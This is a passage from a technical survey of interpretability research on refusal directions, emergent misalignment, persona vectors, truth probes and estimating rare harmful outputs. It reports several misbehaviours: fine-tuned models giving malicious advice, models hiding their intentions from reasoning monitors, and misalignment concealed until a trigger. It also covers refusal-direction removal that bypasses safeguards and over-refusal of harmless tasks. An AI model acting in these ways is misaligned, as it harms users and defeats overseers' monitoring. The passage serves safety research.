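Changing the training data may also protect a model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied opening words can raise the stable rank of refusal and make removing a single direction less effective. If so, a single direction controls refusal partly because of how developers write refusals, and the number of directions could change from one generation of models to the next.

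### Does the refusal direction describe the failures?

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests that the model handles correctly. The requests it handles wrongly may differ from these in some other way. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines one kind of failure, in which Llama 3.1 8B refuses a harmless task, such as translating a violent sentence or labeling its sentiment, because the text looks dangerous.

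A second direction, the difference of means between harmless requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, had a cosine of 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction at layer 17. That is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, but the refusal direction still accounts for only 17 percent of the second direction's squared length. Removing the refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Steering with a separate correction for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and did less damage to the correct ones.

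The activations for mistaken refusals were close to those for answered requests from the same task, and the difference between the two groups varied from task to task. Maskey and colleagues also found that more principal components were required to account for 80 percent of the variance in mistaken refusals than in correct refusals. This second result is weaker evidence that the failures have many dimensions, because the activations differ strongly by task and some of the extra components may describe the tasks. Answered requests from the same tasks would be a better comparison than correct refusals.

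A direction can also steer well because it points to the centre of a group, even if it separates individual cases poorly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares questions that a small model declines with questions that it answers wrongly. The difference of means has 96 percent of its length in the plane of the first two principal components, where the wrong answers also vary most among themselves. The direction that best separates individual cases has only 47 percent of its length in that plane, and is closer to the difference of means after whitening. Sadeghi and Becker found the same split between steering and detection for truthfulness and sentiment.

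When a model answers a harmful request, the refusal direction may do little to explain why. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. According to *Minionese*, a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. The coordinate along the refusal direction would then be low for almost every harmful request the model answers, whatever the cause. A redraw test at an earlier layer, using activations from other harmful requests, would be more informative.

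## Do other failures of language models share a few directions?

Refusal is one decision with two outcomes, so it may not be surprising that a few directions can control it. Other failures look very different from one another. A model may suggest a crime, flatter its user, misstate a fact or fail to combine two facts it has learned. Some researchers think many of these behaviours share a modest number of directions, because models learned them together from human text. The evidence is strongest for broad misbehaviour and much more mixed for factual errors.

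### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Similar behavior appeared in models without safety training and in models trained by reinforcement learning, where the only signal was a reward for wrong answers.

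Wang and colleagues looked for the directions behind this with a sparse autoencoder that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activity on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning.
2. They kept 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They added each of these directions to the original model's activations, as strongly as they could while keeping at least 90 percent of its answers coherent.
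4. They selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment, and subtracted them from the activations of the misaligned models.

These features increased misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the misaligned ones. In ordinary text, the strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in its activity alone separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

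Passing both the addition and subtraction tests is good evidence for the control claim, as it was for refusal. But ten is the number of features the researchers kept, not an estimate of the dimension, and the ten directions overlap more than random features do. The differences between their effects are better evidence about the dimension. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features. A single direction could make misbehaviour stronger or weaker, but could not easily produce such different kinds.

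A very small change to the weights can cause emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that induced it with a single *rank-1 adapter*. Such an adapter adds baᵀ, the product of two vectors, to one weight matrix, and training adjusts only a and b. For an input x, this changes the matrix's output by (a·x)b, which is always a multiple of b. A change along one direction at one layer was therefore enough, although later layers may have spread its effect over many directions.

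Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, searched for features in a way that doesn't require comparing two models. They sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts from one model. For each answer, they estimated how much a feature contributed by

−(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d),

where d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer. The first factor measures how much a step along d would raise the answer's probability. The second measures how far the activation already lies along d. A feature scores highly only if it can promote the answer and is active on the prompt.

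They applied this to a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of answers, and to a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding its direction to other models increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other feature they tried. The feature responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produces violent or extreme rhetoric. Misalignment and undesirable validation may therefore share a cause, though an exaggerated style could also raise both scores. The attribution result somewhat favours a shared cause, because it comes from answers the models gave without steering.

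### Does the direction carry over between training sets?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers for models trained on different harmful datasets. The directions were strikingly similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and they proposed that emergent misalignment converges on one direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this happened because the datasets had the same format, in which a user asks for advice. They repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. The cosines here are averages over layers:

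| Model | One training set | The other training set | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes, as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice | The same advice, as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes, as code | −0.12 |

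Training on bad medical advice gave a direction closer to the one from training on an odd taste in music than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. Switching a dataset between chat and code, without changing its content, also cut the resulting misalignment by about half on average.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3 percent. Removing a direction found in one misaligned model is therefore not a safe way to fix another. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing one barely changes the coordinate along the other at that layer, and the increase must have another cause. Removing a random direction would show how much of the increase comes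 from ordinary damage to the model.

Within the advice format, the similarity extends to the parts of the network involved. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units within attention layers, by how far each moved the original model's activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand.

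Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment in every case:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine prompts, each answered 16 times, and none of the training sets was in code format. These rates support convergence among similar datasets, which Li and colleagues do not dispute.

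How widely misbehaviour spreads also depends on the data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that it spreads more evenly across subjects than across tasks. Models trained to be bad tutors in one subject were bad tutors in others, but misbehaved less when asked to write a critique. Li and colleagues could predict much of the pattern before any training from the cosine distance between each test prompt's activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. The trained models' answers tended to be less malicious at greater distances, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance predicts individual answers less well than this figure suggests, because they grouped prompts at similar distances before calculating the correlation and chose the best layer for each combination.

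Some misaligned behaviour barely spreads beyond the domain where it appears. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on advice that was reasonable in its original context, such as telling scientists to keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 12 and 31 percent, but on the usual test questions for emergent misalignment it stayed at or below 2 percent. Bakman and colleagues could isolate the unwanted behaviour in each domain as a single vector. Because each domain has its own direction, a search for a general misalignment direction could miss the behaviour.

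### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions more directly. They ran a model with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be kind, and took the difference in its activations as a *persona vector* for evil. They extracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in the same way. They also found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along persona directions, which could explain emergent misalignment. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors steer sycophancy about as well as purpose-built ones. Normal behaviour may also have a direction. Research on Anthropic's *assistant axis* links the helpful manner of chat models to one direction in a space of possible personas.

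*Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the hallucination trait as inventing details to seem knowledgeable, which is narrower than the name suggests. A model that has learned a wrong date does not show this tendency when it gives that date, so the trait's vector may not predict the error.

A persona vector taken from a model can still steer it after fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model reduced the misaligned answers and raised the honesty score above its original level.

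Li and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment amounts to adopting an evil persona. They argue that if it did, a model told to be evil would, like a fine-tuned one, show less malice on prompts further from the fine-tuning data. In four models, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with an evil instruction. But with the instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. A fine-tuned model could also have a persona that is active only on some prompts. The comparison is evidence against the claim that a persona affects every answer equally, which is stronger than the claim that a persona direction contributes to the behaviour.

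### Truth and factual errors

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones and still work on other datasets. To test whether such directions merely pick up wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on wording alone. On two of the published transfers between datasets, these classifiers did much worse than chance, because wording cues from the first dataset predicted the opposite label in the second. The directions from activations transferred far better, so wording can't explain those two results.

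Later studies measured transfer with the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that always ranks false examples above true ones gives 0. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), detectors trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. When "not" was added to the same statements, detectors from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

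A second direction can explain the reversal, as Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed. Suppose true statements differ from false ones by u + v when the sentence is affirmative and by u − v when it is negated, with u and v perpendicular. A detector trained on affirmative sentences learns u + v. On negated ones, the difference between true and false along that direction is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

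If v is longer than u, every judgement tends to come out backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence cancels v and leaves u.

Detectors transfer less consistently between question sets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained detectors on TruthfulQA, where they scored above 0.87 in all models with at least a billion parameters. Most scored between 0.18 and 0.33 on HaluEval, another benchmark, and they scored 0.51 to 0.76 on FEVER. A detector that scores 0.18 still carries signal, since reversing it would give 0.82, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples.

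*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth directions from different tasks had cosines below 0.5, and that detectors transferred only between tasks whose directions aligned. It concludes that models have no universal truth direction. The "orthogonal" in the title overstates the finding, because even a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have both general and specific truth directions. They built datasets of statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a detector trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But all of these detectors were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting *sycophantic lying*, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the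 user. One detector trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

This joint detector shows that one direction can track truthfulness in many settings, but not that the settings share a mechanism. Suppose seven kinds of falsehood had seven perpendicular directions. Their normalised sum would have a cosine of 0.38 with each, and could still detect all seven if the signals were strong. It would miss an eighth kind whose direction was perpendicular to the other seven. Ying and colleagues raise the same possibility to explain their steering results in Llama 3.1 8B. Directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5 percent change in the odds. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07.

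They also found a formula that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For detectors with weights w_A and w_B, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The formula equals the correlation between the two detectors' scores on the test data. A detector whose scores closely follow those of a good detector must be nearly as good, so the result is less surprising than it looks, and computing it requires a detector already trained on the second dataset. It does explain why ordinary cosines can mislead. They count differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

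Further training can also make a model's representations of different kinds of falsehood less alike. Detectors built on factual, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B and 8B Llama models without chat training, but 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. A truth direction found in one version of a model may therefore work less well in the next.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to stop detectors from relying on features such as answer length, a possible cause of poor transfer. Correct answers tend to be shorter, so a detector may learn length instead of correctness. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's own answers and trained the detector to judge whether that word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong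 one, so the detector could not use the answer's length or style. Small neural networks trained this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They beat conventional detectors in five of six comparisons.

The networks also did better than linear detectors in most tests, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses some of the signal. Their labels make this conclusion hard to judge. Suppose one coordinate records whether the answer is correct, and a second records whether the added word is "True". The label then depends on whether the two match. A small network can compute this, but a weighted sum of the two coordinates cannot express it. Correctness itself could still lie along one direction. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing something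 like this.

Finally, they projected the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B onto the directions with the largest singular values on TriviaQA and trained new detectors:

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Not significant |

Keeping only 32 directions would lose most of the above-chance signal on PopQA, although testing only on TriviaQA could suggest that a few dozen are enough. Correctness on PopQA could still occupy fewer than 256 dimensions, because a single decisive direction can rank low, as in the threshold example.

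### Interference between concepts

Models often know two facts but fail to combine them. A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong birth year for the author of *1984*. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens when the directions for the two parts overlap, so that each disturbs the other. This applies the idea of superposition, which others used to explain adversarial images, to ordinary questions.

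They measure the overlap without running the combined question. For two simple questions, the *compositional interference* is half the absolute cosine between their activations. With more than two parts, each part's score is the sum of its absolute cosines with the others, divided by the number of parts, and the interference is the largest score. Before computing it, they sort the activations into clusters, such as questions of the same type, and subtract each cluster's average.

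For two-step questions in Llama 3.2 3B, they report a correlation of −0.855 between interference and accuracy. That correlation is across groups of questions with similar interference, and averaging within each group removes most of the noise. For individual questions the correlation is −0.21, so interference accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in whether an answer is right. Interference still helps a tester choose which questions to check. The model failed on 78 percent of these questions even though it could answer both parts. Ranking the questions by interference scored 0.87 on a measure of how well a ranking puts failures first, compared with 0.78 for a random order.

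If the cluster averages aren't subtracted, the correlation for individual questions changes sign, to +0.18. Lu and colleagues explain that accuracy and typical interference differ between pairs of clusters, so pooling the pairs hides a negative trend within each one. This explanation is reasonable, but they identified the clusters by looking at plots, which leaves some room for choice.

The pattern also appeared when they tested known facts in ten other languages, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. To test how much the pattern depends on the particular network, they trained 75 small networks on artificial commands such as "jump twice", using identical data but different random starting points. They then ranked each network's likely failures using its own interference scores and, separately, those of each of the other 74. Counting from the worst, a network's own scores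 came 42nd out of 75 on average, slightly better than the 38th expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant but small, so the scores probably reflect the training data more than features of one network.

Interference is a relation between two activations, and each pair of concepts can overlap along a different direction. A model could therefore fail on two questions for the same reason even if the failures have no direction in common, so interference does not imply a failure subspace.

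### The thousand-dimension hypothesis

Africa and Irving (2026), in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, explain why apparently unrelated behaviours might change together. Pretraining text comes from many people in many situations, and knowing one thing about a writer helps to predict other things about them. For example, someone who writes malicious code may be malicious in other ways. Learning these connections helps a model predict the next word, whether or not its developers want the behaviours to be connected. Fine-tuning the model on one behaviour then also changes the behaviours connected to it.

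Several findings fit this account. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, where the features that controlled misalignment responded to dubious or sarcastic characters. Emergent misalignment also occurred in models without safety training, so safety training cannot be its only source. Africa and Irving cite work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) in which persona directions form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. The most direct evidence comes from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that removing discussion of AI from pretraining data can improve alignment later. Format had a strong effect in Li and colleagues' results, which suggests that models connect behaviours through the kind of document they appear in as well as through the character of the writer.

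Africa and Irving hope that about a thousand dimensions can describe how behaviours are connected, far fewer than the trillions of weights in a large model. They reject the idea of a single dimension from good to evil, which would leave developers only one dimension to get right, and the differences between misaligned models support them. The figure of a thousand is a guess. The experiments on personas show that one dimension is too few, but none of them measures the total.

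Model outputs provide another kind of evidence. Golowich and colleagues (2025) studied a table of a model's logits, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible next token after each possible continuation. Africa and Irving report that this table has approximately low rank. If the rank were exactly r, then r numbers per prompt would determine every logit in its row, and any margin defined as a difference between two of those logits would be a weighted sum of the same r numbers. The dependence claim would then hold for many failures at once. The architecture already limits the rank for a single continuation to roughly the size of the activation, but it sets no such limit on the whole table. Because the rank is only approximately low, a low-rank approximation could put a prompt on the wrong side of the failure boundary, for example if the true margin is 0.3 and errors in the margin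 are as large as 0.5.

Africa and Irving worry mainly about what happens when developers act on such a map. Suppose a monitor measures misbehaviour by the coordinate along w, and training penalises high values. A model can then score well either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving through other coordinates. They fear that, with a thousand known dimensions and vastly more unknown ones, training would push the misbehaviour into dimensions nobody is monitoring.

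Something similar has happened with written reasoning. When Baker and colleagues (2025) trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning for signs of cheating, the models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger appears in the context. Neither result shows behaviour moving from one set of activation directions to another, which is the specific fear.

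Wang and colleagues tried to undo emergent misalignment in the insecure-code model. Retraining it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 percent. On broader tests, though, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after longer retraining, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Either incomplete retraining or hidden misalignment could explain this. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than before. Its toxic persona feature, a known direction, was also more active, so measuring it revealed a change that the main test had missed.

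That use of a direction works only while training doesn't target it. Africa and Irving therefore recommend "gentle measurement", which means not optimising against the signals that developers rely on to see what a model is doing. Even then, a model could have goals that don't belong to any persona, and persona directions may miss them. The directions may also change. Those from pretraining describe the range of human behaviour, and Africa and Irving expect that describing a model far more capable than people would require different ones.

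## Can the structure be used to estimate how often a model fails?

A tester can know which direction decides failure without knowing how often a model fails. In the threshold example, the failure rate can be calculated from the bell curve, but nobody has such a formula for the activations of a trained network. Wu and Hilton turned this problem into a test in which a method must estimate the probability that a small language model outputs a particular token. That probability lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the method must use far fewer runs than it would take to see the token appear.

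The token stands in for a failure. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a developer could filter out a single bad token, but researchers can measure the token's true probability by brute force.

### Searching for inputs

Wu and Hilton used three transformers with one, two and four layers, each with 512 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code, with every token drawn independently. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution and picked up to 256 rare output tokens as targets. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce even the most common target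 once on average.

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to the input text. They draw from a distribution that favours inputs likely to produce the target token, then weight each input that does produce it by its original probability divided by its new one. If the new distribution makes such an input 1,000 times as likely, it counts for a thousandth as much.

The simpler method keeps the tokens independent. It computes the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise that logit, and uses the average, s, to adjust the token's probability:

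new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s/T),

where T controls how strong the adjustment is. It then draws new inputs and repeats the calculation. This misses combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs. It changes one token at a time, with gradients suggesting the replacement, and accepts or rejects each change so that inputs with a high target logit come up more often.

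Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target, which may be impossible. The Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

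### Recombining activations

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) needs no successful inputs. It uses the activation just before the model computes its logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and whiten the activations.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target, and call its direction d.
3. Split each activation into a part a along d and a remainder b at a right angle to it.
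4. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² candidate activations.
5. Report the share of candidates that produce the target.

With 65,536 runs, the number of candidates is 4.3 billion, the same as in the brute-force calculation. For each remainder, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. The computer can therefore sort the values of a once and count how many fall in each interval, without checking every pair.

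Recombination helps only if both parts matter. Suppose that a and the relevant part of b are independent Gaussians, and that the target has a probability of one in a billion. If the target depends on a alone, a tester still needs about a billion runs, because new combinations add nothing. If it depends equally on both, about 32,000 runs are enough, because two moderately unusual values can combine to give a very unusual result. If b counts twice as much as a, the tester needs about 100,000 runs.

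This affects the dependence claim. In the threshold example, the shortest failing vector is 3w, so QLD would choose the direction w and gain nothing. A direction at 45 degrees to w would split the decisive coordinate evenly and work much better. The problem is less severe in the benchmark, where the target token has to score higher than 48,261 others and the remainder affects whether it does.

As a baseline, Wu and Hilton also fitted a bell curve to the margin between the target's logit and the highest logit, and read off the chance that the target wins. They scored all the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss,

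p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often was. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve of the form ax^c + b, whose constants they chose using the true probabilities of other targets. Lower scores are better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
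| Bell curve fitted to the margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk's lead was clearest in the largest model, where Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens matter more.

The bell curve was hardly better than a constant, even though the sign of the margin decides the outcome exactly. A coordinate that determines whether the model fails is of little use for estimating rare failures unless the tester also knows how its distribution behaves far from the centre. If failure requires a coordinate above 6, a standard Gaussian gives a probability of one in a billion, while Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, gives about one in 3,500.

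ARC remains more interested in methods like QLD, partly because a developer could train a model to lower the estimate. Training against an importance sampling estimate requires inputs on which the model fails, so it amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on activations would not require such inputs, but it could also lower the estimate by making the method's assumptions false. Africa and Irving have a similar worry about training against known directions.

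### Uncorrelated parts and multilevel splitting

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but QLD treats them as independent. Take the earlier example, in which the coordinate along v is the coordinate along w multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. Suppose a model fails only when both exceed 3, which happens with probability 0.0007. Pairing coordinates from different inputs gives an estimate of 0.000002, about 370 times too low. If the model instead fails only when w·x is above 3 and v·x is between −1 and 1, it never fails, but the same pairing gives an estimate of 0.0009.

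When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling. Enough samples should remove any error from an uneven split, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu find that QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest targets.

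They replace recombination with *multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones:

1. Start with 2,000 whitened activations from random inputs and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the best of the others.
2. Keep the top 40 percent, and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the current cutoff.
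4. Repeat with a higher cutoff until the target wins, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹. The random steps need a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu use a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each whitened coordinate, and treat the 512 coordinates as independent. The method still assumes independence, but the assumption is now part of an explicit formula that researchers can test and replace.

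The estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a Gaussian gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 targets, while the standard choice did so for one. A version that let coordinates be extreme together did so for none, which is only one target fewer than the standard choice. A sampled activation may also match no prompt, as in Mishra and colleagues' result on steering.

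### The cost of an underestimate

Which method comes out ahead depends on the penalty for guessing too low. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q with

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, taken from q to p.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so no adjustment using the true answers is necessary. The number α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5 they cost about the same, and at α = 2 the formula is almost exactly the Itakura–Saito loss:

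| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

They ran all the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, after fixing a bug that had made QLD look worse. The average losses were:

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
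|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Splitting is more accurate than QLD overall but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, and at α = 2 a few of these underestimates outweigh all the other errors. QLD is less affected because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling falls from first place to last because it often finds no successful input and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had replaced those zeros with a sensible small number.

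These averages are poor in absolute terms. By the same formula, answering "one in ten million" for every target would score at most 16 at α = 1.5, and always answering "one in 100,000" would score at most about 8 at α = 2. These constant guesses do about as well as the best average in the table, or better, without running a model. However, they require knowing the range of probabilities in advance, and they do not distinguish rarer targets from more common ones. After Wu and Hilton's adjustment, every method beat the best constant guess on average. The raw estimates therefore contain information about which outputs are rarer, but a tester could not safely read them as probabilities.

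The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves an error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD in every model at α = 1.5, but its advantage remained when they gave extra weight to the rarest targets.

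Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target. By their count, one estimate takes roughly as many arithmetic operations as eight million ordinary runs of the two-layer model. The brute-force reference uses the same ordinary runs for all the targets, so estimating 256 targets by splitting takes about half as much arithmetic as the reference. The comparison would favor splitting more in a large model, where splitting would still work only with the last step of a much longer calculation.

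### Steering as a sampling aid

Chat models usually choose each token at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often this happens for a given prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
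|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing. To save samples, Angell and colleagues partly remove the refusal direction r from each activation h,

h − λ(r·h)r, with λ between 0 and 1,

which makes harmful answers common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

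Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would almost never give, and the importance weights become erratic. Mixing the steered model's token probabilities with the original's limits these problems, as does steering only the first few tokens and letting the original model finish the answer. The settings, including λ, are chosen on a tenth of the requests with the cross-entropy method, which also underlies iCEred.

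The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested on 20 leading questions, worked in the same way and saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

This use of a direction requires much weaker assumptions than the dependence claim. The weights correct for the steering, so the direction only has to make failures common without making them very different from the model's usual failures. A poor direction means more samples are needed, but it does not bias the estimate as long as the steered model can still produce every failing answer. In practice, a limited sample may miss some kinds of failure.

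Some published estimates are far too small for the experiments to check. One is five in a trillion, but 10,000 ordinary samples reveal little about probabilities below one in 10,000. Larger probabilities are easier to confirm. The estimates also depend strongly on how a prompt is worded. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully, but the estimate for one paraphrase was 19 percent.

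Because of this sensitivity, an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to deployment. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the harm probability for a sample of prompts and find the share F(τ) whose harm probability is at most τ. If future prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10 percent, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such prompt. Estimates from 30 percent of the paraphrased requests predicted this risk well on the other 70 percent. Real users may send prompts from a different distribution.

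### Changing the weights instead

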